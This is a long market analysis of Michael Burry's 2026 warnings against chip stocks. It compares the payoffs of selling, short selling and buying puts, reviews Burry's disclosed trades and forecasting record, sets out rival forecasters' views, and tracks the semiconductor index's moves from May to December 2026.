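Burry told most readers only to sell their chip stocks, a choice that depends less on when prices fall than betting against the stocks does. By December 4, 2026, the chip-stock fund SOXX was 21% below its May 8 price, so readers who sold on May 8 had avoided a substantial loss. But anyone who bought the SOXX puts Burry disclosed in April and kept them until December 4 had probably lost most of the money they spent on them.

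### Selling before the top

Burry first told owners of chip stocks to sell on April 24, two weeks before his warning made headlines. "If I still had longs in this space, I would sell them here," he wrote (Suresh, 2026, *Michael Burry Says SOX 'Will Return To Earth'*). ("Longs" are investments that gain when prices rise.) SOXX rose from about $461 that day to $520 on May 8, so a reader who sold at once missed a 13% gain.

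The obvious alternative is to hold on and leave once prices start to fall. Suppose an investor plans to sell when the fund has dropped 20% from its highest price. To beat someone who sold immediately, the fund first has to rise by more than:

20% / (100% − 20%) = 25%

Among the industry booms that Greenwood and colleagues studied, those that ended in a crash first rose another 30% on average. An investor who then sold after a 20% fall from the peak would get 1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04 times the original price, only 4% more than by selling at once. A tighter limit, such as 9%, could keep more of the gain but risks selling much too soon. The Nasdaq Composite fell almost 10% in early January 2000, which would have triggered a sale, and then rose for two more months.

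This arithmetic supports Burry's view that people who held on were betting on their own ability to get out near the top. But it assumes that a crash is coming, and almost half of those earlier booms did not crash within two years. Burry's record shows what selling can cost when no crash follows. In January 2023 he posted "Sell", and two months later he admitted he had been wrong. The Miami Herald says the market then rose 131%, which fits the Nasdaq Composite, while the S&P 500 rose about 80%.

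Moneywise also quotes Burry as saying in May that it was time "to consider taking profits", which is milder than "almost entirely". Selling half of a holding halves any later gain or loss, which suits an investor who finds Burry's argument plausible but doubts his timing.

### Selling, shorting and buying puts

The table shows what each response would earn or lose by mid-January 2027, starting from a SOXX price of $520 on May 8. It excludes interest, fees and taxes, and uses a standard pricing formula's estimate of $10 for the cost of a put with a $330 strike.

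| | Up 30%, to $676 | Unchanged, at $520 | Down 20%, to $416 | Down 40%, to $312 | Down 60%, to $208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one share | +$156 | $0 | −$104 | −$208 | −$312 |
| Sell half of it | +$78 | $0 | −$52 | −$104 | −$156 |
| Sell all of it | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sell a borrowed share short | −$156 | $0 | +$104 | +$208 | +$312 |
| Buy one put, own no shares | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 | +$8 | +$112 |

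The put returns the most relative to its cost if prices collapse, but it loses everything if they fall by only 20%, to about where SOXX stood in early December.

Short selling does well in that column, but only for someone who could keep the position open. SOXX was trading at $605 on June 4, according to FinancialContent's *iShares Trust S&P Semiconductor Index Fund* (2026), so a short seller who had started on May 8 was losing $85 a share. Brokers demand more collateral as losses grow, and a seller who can't provide it has to buy the shares back. A losing short also becomes a larger part of a portfolio as the price rises, unlike a losing holding, which shrinks.

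Micron's shares were even more dangerous to short. They closed at $746.79 on May 8. Burry sold them short at the start of July at $1,051.87, according to Channelchek's *Michael Burry Says This Market Feels Like 1999*. Someone who shorted Micron at the May 8 price because of his warning would have been down 41% by the time Burry did.

In his June 2 post, Burry warned readers against short selling for similar reasons. A short can earn at most 100%, and usually earns much less. Sensible short sellers therefore close losing positions quickly and don't add to them, but in a market that mostly rises, this "can lead to death by a thousand cuts". He noticed that many subscribers were hoping for a crash because they had bet on one, and he distinguished such bets from holding a cautious portfolio in an expensive market. His own habit was to stop investing new cash, trim some holdings, and only later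 buy puts.

His bets were also smaller than "a significant leveraged short position" might suggest. *Michael Burry Makes Strong Bet On Big Tech, Semis Falling In 2027* (Malik, 2026) reports that on May 4 puts made up about 6.9% of his portfolio, which he called "a little above my normal maximum", and short sales made up another 2.5%. If every put had expired worthless, he would have lost about 7% of his portfolio.

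Puts provide leverage because they can gain as much from a fall in price as a much larger short sale. On the same estimate as in the table, a $10 put on SOXX initially gained about as much from a small fall as shorting $44 of the fund. If all of Burry's puts had been like that one, the 6.9% of his portfolio in puts would have worked like a short sale worth about 30% of the portfolio. Burry could afford to lose the premium, the price he paid for the puts, but a reader who put half their savings into the same contracts would have risked losing all of that money.

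### The SOXX puts

The $330 strike was about 27% below SOXX's close on the Monday after Burry disclosed the puts, according to Webull. By May 8 the fund had risen so much that it would have to fall 37% for the puts to be worth anything at expiry.

An option's price is its intrinsic value plus its time value. If SOXX trades at $300, a put with a $330 strike has an intrinsic value of $30. Time value is what buyers pay for the chance that the fund will fall further before expiry. With SOXX at $520, the puts had no intrinsic value, so their whole price was time value, which shrinks to zero by expiry.

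Put options that expire later cost more. In June Burry considered betting against Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose shares cost around $212. He found that a put expiring in December 2026 cost about $6.75 and one expiring in June 2027 about $13, according to Fortune (2026). If the two puts had similar strike prices, the extra six months nearly doubled the price.

Burry did not say what he paid for the SOXX puts, but the Black-Scholes formula gives a rough estimate. It calculates an option's price from the share price, the strike price, the time until expiry, interest rates and volatility (how much the share price is expected to swing). The estimates below assume annual volatility of 50% and an interest rate of 4%.

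| Date | SOXX price | Fall needed to reach the strike | Estimated value of one put |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | about $461 | 28% | $18 |
| May 8 | $520 | 37% | $10 |
| June 4 | $605 | 45% | $4 |
| December 4 | $413, adjusted for the split | 20% | $3 |

SOXX split its shares three for one in early November, turning each old share into three new ones worth a third as much (Thoelcke, 2026, *SOXX Is Splitting 3-for-1 Again*). Option contracts adjust in the same way, so one put on 100 shares at $330 became three puts on 100 shares each at $110. SOXX's quoted price on December 4 was $137.60, 25% above the new strike, so the price would have to fall by 20% within six weeks to reach the strike.

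From April 24 to December 4 the fund fell by about 10%, but the put lost more than four fifths of its estimated value. Volatility was probably higher in December than the table assumes. At 65% volatility, the put would have been worth about $6, a third of its original price. To profit at expiry, someone who paid $18 needed SOXX below $312, or $104 after the split.

Burry himself had apparently sold these puts by mid-October. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Says Stocks Could Peak Within 9 Months*, reports that Burry was then closing nearly all his bearish positions except those on the Nasdaq-100, another chip fund, Palantir and Oracle. If he kept the SOXX puts until then, he probably lost most of the premium.

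The puts also covered a shorter period than his forecast. In May he allowed for up to another year of rising prices, but the puts expired after eight months. In October he predicted a major market peak within nine months, by July 2027, but his new puts expired in April and June. Duprey pointed out that Burry could be right about the peak and still lose everything he had paid for them. Burry could buy later puts as the old ones neared expiry, but he would have to pay another premium each time.

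### How investors who are right lose money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why short selling by well-informed traders might not correct an overpriced market. (Arbitrage here means trading against a wrong price.) Most of these traders manage other people's money. Their clients can't easily tell a bad trade from a good one that hasn't paid off yet, so they judge managers by recent results and withdraw money after losses.

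Shleifer and Vishny's model describes this with one equation:

money left in the fund = starting money − a × trading loss

If *a* is 1, the manager's fund shrinks only by its trading losses. If *a* is larger, clients also withdraw money. Suppose a manager with $100 million sold $50 million of SOXX short on May 8, and SOXX rose 16% by June 4. The manager would lose about $8 million on the trade. If *a* is 3, the loss and withdrawals together would leave the manager with about $75 million, while the short position would have grown to $58 million. To bring the short position back to half of the fund, the manager would have to buy about $20 million of SOXX, which would push the price up, further in the wrong direction.

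The manager therefore has the least money to bet against the bubble just when shares are most overpriced. Managers who expect this will bet less from the start, so mispricing can last even when many professionals recognise it.

In 2006, Burry's mortgage bets were losing money and some clients wanted to leave, so he blocked withdrawals from the part of his fund that held those bets. The clients were furious, but he kept the position until it paid off. By 2026, Scion managed only his own money, according to WTOP's *7 Michael Burry Stocks and Bearish Bets to Watch* (2025), so he had no client withdrawals to worry about and could wait as long as he could afford the premiums.

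Professional investors can also make money by going along with a bubble. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, examined the holdings of 53 hedge-fund managers from 1998 to 2000. The funds as a group bought into the bubble. In September 1999, expensive technology stocks made up 29% of their shareholdings, compared with 17% of the whole market. The funds then reduced many of these holdings before prices fell, which suggests that they had gone along with the bubble deliberately. Their filings didn't show short sales, so Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns and found no sign that hidden shorts had offset the technology holdings.

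Julian Robertson of Tiger Management was one of the best-known managers who refused to join the dot-com boom. The cheap, unfashionable shares he held did badly, and clients withdrew billions of dollars. In March 2000, shortly after the Nasdaq peaked, he announced that he was closing his funds.

These findings weaken the case for professionals to follow Burry's advice, since the hedge funds earned more by holding their stocks for a while than they would have by selling early. The findings are less useful to the readers he was addressing. The funds had research staff and constant access to the market, and they sold one stock at a time. Although they did well on average, some managers sold too late.

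### Burry's trades in 2026

Burry's posts are the only source for his 2026 trades, and he seldom gave their size. Large US investment managers have to list their holdings every quarter, but Scion's last such filing covered September 2025, according to INDmoney.

Even those filings left out the strike price, expiry date and premium of his options. They gave the value of the shares the options covered, according to Rim's *Michael Burry, of “Big Short” fame, discloses options bets against Nvidia*. His puts covered $912 million of Palantir shares and $187 million of Nvidia shares, so headlines called them a $1.1 billion bet. Burry replied on X that the Palantir puts had cost him only $9.2 million.

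The list below draws in part on two reports not cited earlier. *Michael Burry Shorts Stocks & an ETF*, a thread on the Motley Fool's forum, describes Burry's Oracle trade in July. 凤凰网's *大空头”，削减空头仓位* (2026) gives the fullest account of his November 25 portfolio review. QQQ tracks the Nasdaq-100, and SMH is a chip-stock fund similar to SOXX.

| Date | Trade | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| January | Revealed an options bet against Oracle | Fortune |
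| Late February to April | Bought shares in software and payment companies, including Microsoft, Adobe, Salesforce and PayPal | IBTimes UK |
| April 24 | Disclosed new puts on SOXX, alongside puts on QQQ and Nvidia | Webull |
| May 4 | Disclosed more SOXX puts, and March 2027 puts on QQQ ($525 strike) and Nvidia ($125); shorted Palantir at $147 and also had a short on Tesla | Malik |
| May 6 | Added to his puts on SOXX, QQQ and Nvidia | Jain |
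| June 2 | Replaced his QQQ puts with ones at a higher strike; kept a large SOXX position | Suresh |
| July 2 | Disclosed a short on Micron, adding to bets against Nvidia, Applied Materials and SOXX | Channelchek |
| July 2 | Bet against the machinery maker Caterpillar | Fortune |
| Mid-July | Sold half of his Oracle puts at a profit | *Michael Burry Shorts Stocks & an ETF* |
| Week of October 12 | Moved nearly all his bearish bets into puts on the Nasdaq-100 and SMH; kept puts on Palantir and Oracle | Duprey |
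| November 5 | Sold 25% of his chip-fund puts | Tiarsmith |
| November 12 | Doubled his Nasdaq-100 puts and bought back SMH puts | Tiarsmith |
| November 20 | Bought Nvidia call options | 凤凰网 |
| November 25 | Said he had sold all his Nasdaq-100 puts; kept puts on Palantir and the insurer MetLife | 凤凰网 |

The list does not show how much money he made. The Oracle puts were profitable, and Palantir fell from his short price of $147 to $135.91 the next day. He sold the old QQQ puts at a loss in June, and probably the SOXX puts too. According to 金融界's *大空头”突然转向！清仓纳指看跌期权、当前几乎全面做多 英伟达交易计划曝光* (2026), he said on November 25 that a considerable part of his cash, then about a quarter of the portfolio, came from profits on puts. Those profits may or may not have exceeded the premiums he lost earlier in the year.

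Publishing a trade can also make it more profitable. Micron's shares fell about 5.5% on the news that Burry had shorted them. He disclosed his bearish positions, but with so many subscribers and such wide press coverage, he stood to gain if his readers sold the stocks he was betting against.

### From doubling his bet to owning shares

On November 12 Burry doubled his Nasdaq-100 puts at a strike about 20% below the index. The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026) reports that he had sold them all within two weeks. On November 25 the index briefly traded 20% below its October high, but judging by QQQ's prices, it was still roughly 10% above his strike.

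The puts could still gain value because a buyer can sell an option long before it expires. If the index fell towards the strike and investors became more fearful, buyers would pay more for the puts. In the spring, by contrast, SOXX had risen soon after Burry bought puts on the fund. He could profit from the November trade if the index fell quickly and he sold in time, whereas a SOXX put held to expiry would be profitable only if the fund fell enormously by a fixed date.

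In his November 25 review, Burry called himself "temporarily almost entirely long", as Ehsan quotes him. He was still looking for stocks to short, but market fear had made most puts expensive, even on companies only slightly connected to AI data centers. Selling shares short was cheaper, but he thought the potential reward didn't justify the risk. He had told readers to get out of chip stocks, and his own larger holdings included the online retailers MercadoLibre and JD.com.

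The Nvidia calls were an exception, a short-term trade on a rebound. On November 20 he paid a few dollars each for calls that would pay off at expiry only if the shares rose a lot, though earlier that month he had told Nvidia's optimists to "Get out". By November 25 the calls had doubled in price. He still planned to bet against Nvidia once the mood improved and its shares approached $200.

On December 1, Werther (2026), in *Überraschung*, still described Burry's short positions as largely closed, but Burry had already opened new ones. His November 30 post, *Big, Safe Stocks? Ranking the Stock Market's Generals*, covered widely held companies that investors trust to survive a downturn. He disclosed bets against several of them, according to 金融界's *大空头”Burry发文剖析“将军股”，并已做空10只“最安全”股票* (2026), whose headline gives the number as ten. *Neue Big Shorts* (2026) lists Apple and Costco among the targets.

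EconoTimes' *Unverified Account Claim Links Michael Burry to Bearish Positions in 10 Stocks* (2026) traced a similar list, and a claim that Burry's Apple puts expire in summer 2027, to an X account that tracks him. The other two reports support the claim that he made the bets, but not necessarily every detail on that list.

Burry argued that such "generals" hold out longest and then fall too. The drug makers Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Merck held up for months after the dot-com peak, but by mid-2002 they were 47% to 59% below their highs. Walmart and McDonald's peaked about a year after the wider market in the 2008 crisis and eventually fell by 20% to 25%. If that pattern repeats, readers who moved from chip stocks into Apple or Costco in May will only have delayed some of their losses, while those who raised cash, as he advised, will have avoided them.

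## How other investors and analysts responded

Most of the well-known investors and strategists who discussed the rally in May and June 2026 didn't mention Burry, and some spoke before he published his warning. Several agreed that the market resembled the dot-com boom but expected it to rise for another year or more. Others thought the comparison was wrong because of companies' profits. The S&P 500 rose after most of Burry's public warnings between 2019 and 2023, which gives jokes about his record some basis, but he made too few warnings to show whether he can forecast the market.

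### The same comparison with a later date

Paul Tudor Jones, the hedge-fund manager who profited from the crash of October 1987, told CNBC's *Squawk Box* that the market felt like 1999, about a year before technology shares peaked. He spoke on Thursday, May 7, the day before Burry's long drive (Jain, 2026, *Paul Tudor Jones Draws Apple II Parallel For ChatGPT, Claude Code*), though press reports often present his remarks as an echo of Burry's or a reply to them. (Tully gives May 8.) Jones thought the rally had "another year or two to run". He had already compared the market to 1999 in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

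Jones based his estimate on the productivity booms that followed the personal computer and the commercial internet, which he said lasted four to five and a half years. He put the AI boom at 50–60% complete, investingLive (2026) reports. Those figures leave more time than he allowed:

shortest: 4 years × 40% = 1.6 years

longest: 5.5 years × 50% = 2.75 years

The answer also depends on when the boom began. If it began with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, a boom of the same length would end between November 2026 and May 2028.

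Jones expected the rally to end badly. He said that if shares rose another 40%, the US stock market would be worth 300–350% of GDP and "breathtaking" corrections would follow. He also said he had recently bought more AI stocks, though not which ones or when, so he stood to gain if the rally continued. His forecast was closer to Burry's than the headlines suggest, since Burry allowed for up to another year of gains, and the two men differed mainly in how they invested.

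Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at Wells Fargo, advised clients in a May 12 note: "Don't fight the tape. Own AI" (Edwards, 2026, in *Wells Fargo*). Kwon called AI a bubble and compared it with the railway mania of the 1800s, but expected little downside until growth slowed, core inflation picked up sharply or the conflict with Iran became a "hot war". He argued that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was feeding the bubble, because expensive oil hurt other companies and left investors with nothing else to buy. The more common view was that hopes of peace had lifted chip stocks. Kwon's advice also suited Wells Fargo's business, since banks like it earn fees when clients trade and when technology companies raise money.

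Dan Niles, who runs Niles Investment Management, told the website Coinage on May 29 that the market was in a bubble with "at least a year to go". He compared 2026 with 1997 and 1998, when the S&P 500 fell 11% and 19% during the year but ended each year with a large gain. He also expected chip stocks to be down 30–50% at some point in 2027 (Guzman, 2026, *Dan Niles*). Both forecasts could be right only if the rally lasted until the end of May 2027 and the crash came within the following seven months. Niles was optimistic about Nvidia, Intel and Micron, but had recently advised holding more cash.

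In late May, Webull carried a Benzinga article that contrasted Burry's warning with the view of Giuseppe Sette, president of the research company Reflexivity. Sette pointed out that investors had feared tariffs, the war, oil prices and inflation in turn, and that none had ended the rally. His point about false alarms is fair, but the dot-com boom also continued through several scares before it ended.

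### Profits as the difference

On May 10, Ed Yardeni, whose firm sells market research, raised his year-end target for the S&P 500 from 7,700 to 8,250, the highest among the leading forecasters. He said he had never seen analysts raise their profit forecasts so quickly (Ma, 2026, *Market guru Yardeni sees S&P 500 hitting 8,250 this year*). At the end of May he named the rally FEMO, for "fabulous earnings momentum". In Yardeni QuickTakes he contrasted it with the fear of missing out that he thought had driven the 1990s bubble.

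Yardeni's S&P 500 target of 8,250 depended on a high valuation as well as rising profits. He expected companies in the index to earn $375 a share in 2027, which would put the index at 22 times the coming year's earnings. Stocktwits' *Bull Case For US Stocks Intact Despite ‘Melt-Up’ Fears* reports that this was the top of the range he called reasonable on Bloomberg Television in late May. Using other analysts' higher forecast of $394.52, the ratio would be just under 21. Yardeni also doubted there would be another big selloff before the end of the year.

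Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush told CNBC on May 11 that the Nasdaq Composite would reach 30,000 within a year, about 14% above its last close, and that the rally would continue for two years. "The haters will hate," he added, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Wedbush’s Daniel Ives predicts Nasdaq to hit 30,000 over the next year* (2026). *Nasdaq seen hitting 30,000, S&P 500 exceeding 8,000 level* (Khan, 2026) presents his comments as a dismissal of Burry, but Ives does not name Burry in any of the quoted remarks. Ives has an unusually direct interest in the subject because an exchange-traded fund of AI stocks carries his name.

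His team also defended Oracle that week. Edwards reports that they calculated Oracle's capital expenditure at only about 9% of its $553 billion in contracts for future sales, compared with about 34% at similar companies. But that measure treats OpenAI's contracts, probably about half of the total, as being as safe as the rest. Cathie Wood's Ark Invest, whose funds hold many technology shares, made the more familiar point that such shares had much lower P/Es than in the dot-com bubble.

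The longest direct reply to Burry was *THE BIG SHORT IS THE WRONG SCRIPT*, an essay by the pseudonymous newsletter writer wsissener that ends with an advertisement for the writer's stock picks. Its best example is Sandisk, whose shares rose from about $50 to $1,562 in roughly 14 months while their forward P/E fell from 45 to under 10, which implies that expected profit per share rose about 140-fold, from $1.11 to at least $156. The writer concludes that this is the opposite of a bubble, since in a bubble investors pay more for each dollar of profit. This is a good answer to anyone who cites the 784% average gain as proof of a mania, but it doesn't address Burry's claim that the profits won't last. The P/Es of memory makers such as Sandisk are usually lowest just before their profits fall. The writer also describes the Nasdaq-100's P/E of 43 as a forward ratio, although Burry calculated it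 by adjusting reported profits.

wsissener also argues that bubbles produce surpluses, whereas real demand produces shortages, and quotes industry executives in support:

- Jayshree Ullal, chief executive of the network-equipment maker Arista, said on her company's first-quarter earnings call that demand was the best she had seen in her time there. She expected supply problems to last one to two years.
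- Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix, said in March that the memory shortage could last until 2030.
- Sanjay Mehrotra, chief executive of Micron, said that supply would stay well below demand "for the foreseeable future". The essay dates this to the week before, but lists Micron's results from December 2025 as its source.

These executives see orders before anyone else, but all three run companies whose share prices depend on investors believing them. The rule about surpluses also doesn't account for timing, since a shortage can come before a surplus. In 2000 Cisco was so short of components that it committed in advance to buying large amounts. Only a year later did it have a surplus, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

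An experienced trader writing for TheStreet Pro accepted that chip stocks might be close to a peak but expected a mild correction. The trader thought prices would mostly move sideways while profits caught up, because the leading companies had orders stretching years ahead.

### Others who saw danger

Tully, a senior editor at Fortune, sided with Burry on May 13, saying that "sometimes, markets just go crazy." He cited the CAPE and corporate profits, the latter of which were at a record share of US national income and had always fallen back from such peaks.

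Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, called AI "the biggest bubble in history" on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* on June 25. Kim (2026), in *Billionaire who called dot-com crash warns of 'major collapse'*, reports that Grantham urged investors to hold cash and expected a collapse "certainly within a few years". Grantham, like Burry, has a poor record on timing. He called the US market an epic bubble in January 2021, when the S&P 500 was at about half its May 2026 level. According to an early-June article on Webull, the hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio also compared AI with the dot-com bubble and thought US government debt could make a crash worse.

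The strategist Jim Paulsen argues that rallies led by "new era" stocks have usually held up when other shares rose too, and that it has been a warning sign when those stocks surged alone (summarised in 24/7 Wall St., 2026). By mid-May the S&P 500 had gained 7%, but fewer than 55% of its members were above their average price of the past 50 days.

Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, gave much milder warnings. On May 15 he suggested taking profits in early June, citing inflation and the money pouring into technology funds, according to BlockBeats' *Bank of America Warns of AI Frenzy*. A week later his team's Bull & Bear Indicator reached 8.0, its threshold for selling. *BofA’s Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026) reports that fund managers' cash had fallen to 3.9% of their assets. The reasoning is that few buyers remain once professionals have spent their cash on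 shares. But world stocks had fallen by an average of only 2–3% in the two to three months after the 17 earlier signals since 2002. Hartnett still expected investors to favour stocks and commodities into November, according to Market Briefs.

### The joke about Burry and his reply

Burry's critics have adapted the economist Paul Samuelson's 1966 joke that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. A January 2026 headline was *Michael Burry May Have Called 35 Of the Past 5 Recessions* (MacDonald, 2026). By July, the version in a social media meme was 50 of the past two bear markets (Ponsi, 2026, *The End Is Nigh?*). MacDonald still thought Burry was probably right this time. Burry hadn't persuaded Ponsi, who owned Micron, Nvidia and Tesla shares, to sell, but Ponsi was keeping an eye on "the nearest exits".

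Burry opened "Short Thoughts" by claiming he was right in 2000, 2007, and 2019 ("helped by COVID"), in mid-2021 about meme stocks, and in 2023 about "the bank stock run". Every other time he had supposedly called a crash, he wrote, "I had said nothing at all." He said the press had misread his regulatory filings.

Ponsi calls Burry's August 2023 bet against the S&P 500 "disastrous" and notes that the index then gained about 66%. The bet was a set of put options listed in a filing by Burry's firm, Scion, for the end of June. Scion's next filing, for the end of September, no longer listed them, and by then the index had fallen more than 4% since mid-August. Nearly all of the 66% gain came after Burry had closed the position.

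Hostile lists also inflate the count of Burry's failed market predictions. New Trader U's *Michael Burry’s 12 Failed Bets on Market Crashes* (2025) separately lists his 2020 bet against Tesla and his January 2021 prediction that the company would "implode soon", though neither was a call on the market. Tesla's shares were about a quarter higher a year after the prediction, but by the end of 2022 they had lost more than half of their January 2021 value. In 2021 Noble, a member of the WallStreetBets forum, compared 15 years of Burry's forecasts with the S&P 500. According to Business Insider, Noble collected the forecasts from news articles, which is where Burry says the false ones come from.

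Burry's claim that he had otherwise said nothing is untrue. He posted several warnings on Twitter in 2022 and 2023, including the "Sell" that he later admitted was a mistake. He also claimed to have held mostly shares for almost his whole career, but in the second quarter of 2022 Scion sold every holding in its filings except one private-prison company, according to Fortune (2023). The filings leave out many foreign shares, so he may still have owned some of those.

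### What the market did after his warnings

The table lists Burry's own warnings about the whole market or economy. It leaves out bets known only from his filings. The S&P 500 changes exclude dividends, which would have added one or two percentage points a year.

| Date | Warning | Lowest close in the next 12 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2019 | Index funds had created a bubble | −23% | +21% |
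| June 16, 2021 | "Greatest speculative bubble of all time in all things" | −13% | −13% |
| May 2022 | The S&P 500 could fall to 1,862 | −8% to −17%, depending on the day | −6% to +8% |
| June 30, 2022 | The decline was "maybe halfway there" | −6% | +18% |
| September 29, 2022 | Could be "worse than 2008" | −2% | +18% |
| Late November 2022 | An "extended multi-year recession" | −4% to −7% | +12% to +15% |
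| January 31, 2023 | "Sell" | −5% | +19% |

Burry's 2022 forecasts failed most clearly. On June 30 he expected falling profits to bring a second decline as large as the first. Fortune (2022) calculated that this could take the S&P 500 to 2,800, but it never closed below 3,577. The long recession he forecast didn't come either. Fortune (2023) reports that after his "Sell" post, the index gained nearly 3% in two days and Burry deleted his account. A Wall Street Journal article summarised by Validea found that investors would have done better buying the S&P 500 each time he gave a warning than following him.

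Burry's best call of these years was his June 2021 warning of a "mother of all crashes", though it was less impressive than it can look. Fortune (2022) credited him with giving the warning before the value of cryptocurrencies fell from about $3 trillion to $850 billion. But cryptocurrencies were worth about $1.6 trillion when he gave it, and they didn't reach their $3 trillion peak until five months later, in November 2021. Someone who sold at the time of the warning therefore avoided a loss of about half, rather than almost three quarters.

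Some of his claims about other years are harder to judge. The San Francisco Chronicle reported on February 21, 2000 that he was betting against Amazon, whose shares fell by about four fifths over the next year. The bet was a very good one, but it concerned only one company. His 2019 warning about index funds gave no date, and the pandemic, not index funds, caused the 2020 crash. "The bank stock run" could mean the failures of March 2023 or the recovery that followed.

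### Why this record can't settle the matter

The five warnings from May 2022 to January 2023 express one view of one bear market. Counting them as a single forecast leaves three since 2019, and the S&P 500 was lower a year later after only one of them. The index has fallen over about a quarter of all 12-month periods, so someone who issued bearish warnings at random would be right about a quarter of the time. With three warnings:

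chance that a guesser gets at least one right = 1 − 0.75³ = 58%

A skilled forecaster whose bearish calls came true half the time would have a 50% chance of getting no more than one out of three right. Burry's result would therefore be unsurprising for either a skilled forecaster or a less skilled one. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 20 independent warnings, which would take more than 25 years at the rate of three every four years.

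The score also depends on the date used. The S&P 500 was 11% higher six months after the June 2021 warning, 13% lower after twelve months, and 75% higher by May 2026.

Including Burry's 2007 success doesn't solve the problem, because that success is why people track his predictions. Among thousands of fund managers making unusual bets, a few will be spectacularly right by luck, and those are the ones the public hears about. But a count of right and wrong calls ignores how much each one earned. Montgomery Investment Management's *Yardeni v Burry* puts the profit from the mortgage bet at about $700 million for Burry's investors and more than $100 million for Burry himself. An investor can be wrong most of the time and still do well if the losses are small and the occasional gain is that large. Readers who just sell their shares when Burry issues a warning don't get gains like that.

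Yardeni, one of the optimists, has also made forecasts that proved wrong. Montgomery Investment Management recalls that in 1999 he saw a 70% chance that the Year 2000 computer bug would cause a severe global recession. That December he expected share prices to fall for six months and then recover to new highs, with the Dow Jones Industrial Average passing 15,000 by 2005. The Dow did fall over those six months, though not because of computer bugs. It ended 2005 at 10,717.50 and didn't close above 15,000 until 2013.

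### Forecasts with a check date

Many of the views from May and June 2026 can't be tested until 2027 or later. Burry allowed for up to a year of further gains, to May 2027, and Ives's target of 30,000 for the Nasdaq Composite runs to the same month. Jones's "year or two" ends between May 2027 and May 2028, and Grantham's "few years" has no clear end. Niles's forecast for chip stocks runs to the end of 2027. Kwon predicted that AI capital expenditure would reach 3% of US output in the fourth quarter of 2026, but the government won't publish that quarter's output until early 2027.

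That leaves Hartnett's sell signal, Yardeni's two forecasts and the other firms' targets for the S&P 500. The index stood at 7,399 on May 8. Miami Herald's *Ed Yardeni raises S&P 500 target to 8,250* lists Bank of America's target, the only one in the table that is lower than 7,399.

| Forecast | Check date |
|---|---|
| World stocks to fall 2–3%, if they followed the average after Hartnett's earlier signals | July 22 to August 22, 2026 |
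| No second big selloff in 2026 (Yardeni) | December 31, 2026, at the latest |
| S&P 500 at 8,250 (Yardeni) | December 31, 2026 |
| S&P 500 at 8,100 (Oppenheimer) | December 31, 2026 |
| S&P 500 at 8,000 (Deutsche Bank, and Goldman Sachs after raising its target from 7,600 in May) | December 31, 2026 |
| S&P 500 at 7,800 (Morgan Stanley), 7,700 (Citigroup) or 7,600 (JPMorgan) | December 31, 2026 |
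| S&P 500 at 7,100 (Bank of America) | December 31, 2026 |

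## What chip stocks did between May and December 2026

Chip stocks kept rising for six weeks after Burry's May 8 warning. On June 22, the SOX semiconductor index closed at a record 14,634.72, up 24% from May 8. It lost about a fifth of its value in July, recovered roughly two thirds of that loss by early October, and then fell again. On Friday, December 4, it closed at 9,362.48, 20% below its May 8 level but still up 32% for the year. The S&P 500 had lost only 1.4% since the warning.

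### Closing levels

The table uses closing prices, mostly from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) and *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Many reports quote prices from the middle of the trading day, which can differ a lot from the close. The levels for July 31 and November 5 are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

| Date | SOX close | Compared with May 8 |
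|---|---|---|
| May 8 | about 11,770 | |
| June 22 | 14,634.72 | +24% |
| July 31 | about 11,300 | −4% |
| September 30 | 12,628.62 | +7% |
| October 6 | 13,217.82 | +12% |
| October 16 | 11,137.29 | −5% |
| October 30 | 10,688.80 | −9% |
| November 4 | 10,268.65 | −13% |
| November 5 | about 9,010 | −23% |
| November 13 | 10,146.32 | −14% |
| November 20 | 8,408.59 | −29% |
| November 30 | 9,438.71 | −20% |
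| December 3 | 10,002.29 | −15% |
| December 4 | 9,362.48 | −20% |

### Two falls before the record

Chip stocks first dipped on Tuesday, May 12, a day after Burry published his advice to sell. A triple-leveraged fund that bets against the SOX rose 9.2%, according to The Star's *A worrying trend as chip stocks drag market lower* (2026), so the index fell about 3%. One fund manager thought investors were taking profits before a meeting between the United States and China, whose negotiations had centered on chips.

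On June 5 the SOX lost 10.26%, its worst day since March 2020. LeoDex's *Semiconductor Index plunges 10.26% in worst day since 2020* attributes the fall to rising bond yields and Broadcom results that missed expectations. Yields rose after that morning's strong jobs report. Broadcom's June results can't have missed analysts' estimates, because by December the company had beaten them eight times in a row, according to Ehsan, but its forecast may have disappointed investors. Judging by SOXX's prices, the SOX was still about 4% above its May 8 level after the fall, and it set its record ten trading days later.

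### July: doubts about AI spending

The SOX fell 20.6% in July, its worst month since October 2008. Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, linked the fall to growing concern that AI spending would not continue. Some of the spring's biggest winners fell far more than the index. Intel fell 41% to $81.88 and Micron fell 36% to $739, according to Webull. That put Micron slightly below its price on the day of Burry's warning.

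On July 1 Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to rent out spare computing power. The next day the SOX lost 6.7%, Micron lost 13% and the chip-rental company CoreWeave lost almost 14%, according to Emerging Europe's *Memory loss*. The news explains this pattern of losses well, because a company with spare computing power has less reason to order chips, and CoreWeave would face a new competitor.

The Meta report doesn't explain all of the losses. Chip stocks fell 12% over two sessions that week, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026). If they fell 6.7% on July 2, they had already lost about 5.7% the day before, and CoreWeave's delayed reaction suggests that the Meta report came too late to cause much of that earlier drop.

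The Dow Jones Industrial Average set a record during the same two sessions, and a weak jobs report made an interest-rate rise less likely. Investors were selling chip stocks rather than shares in general. Neil Wilson of the investment platform Saxo called the selling later in July a "rotation story", with money moving into energy, consumer staples and real estate, according to Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks*.

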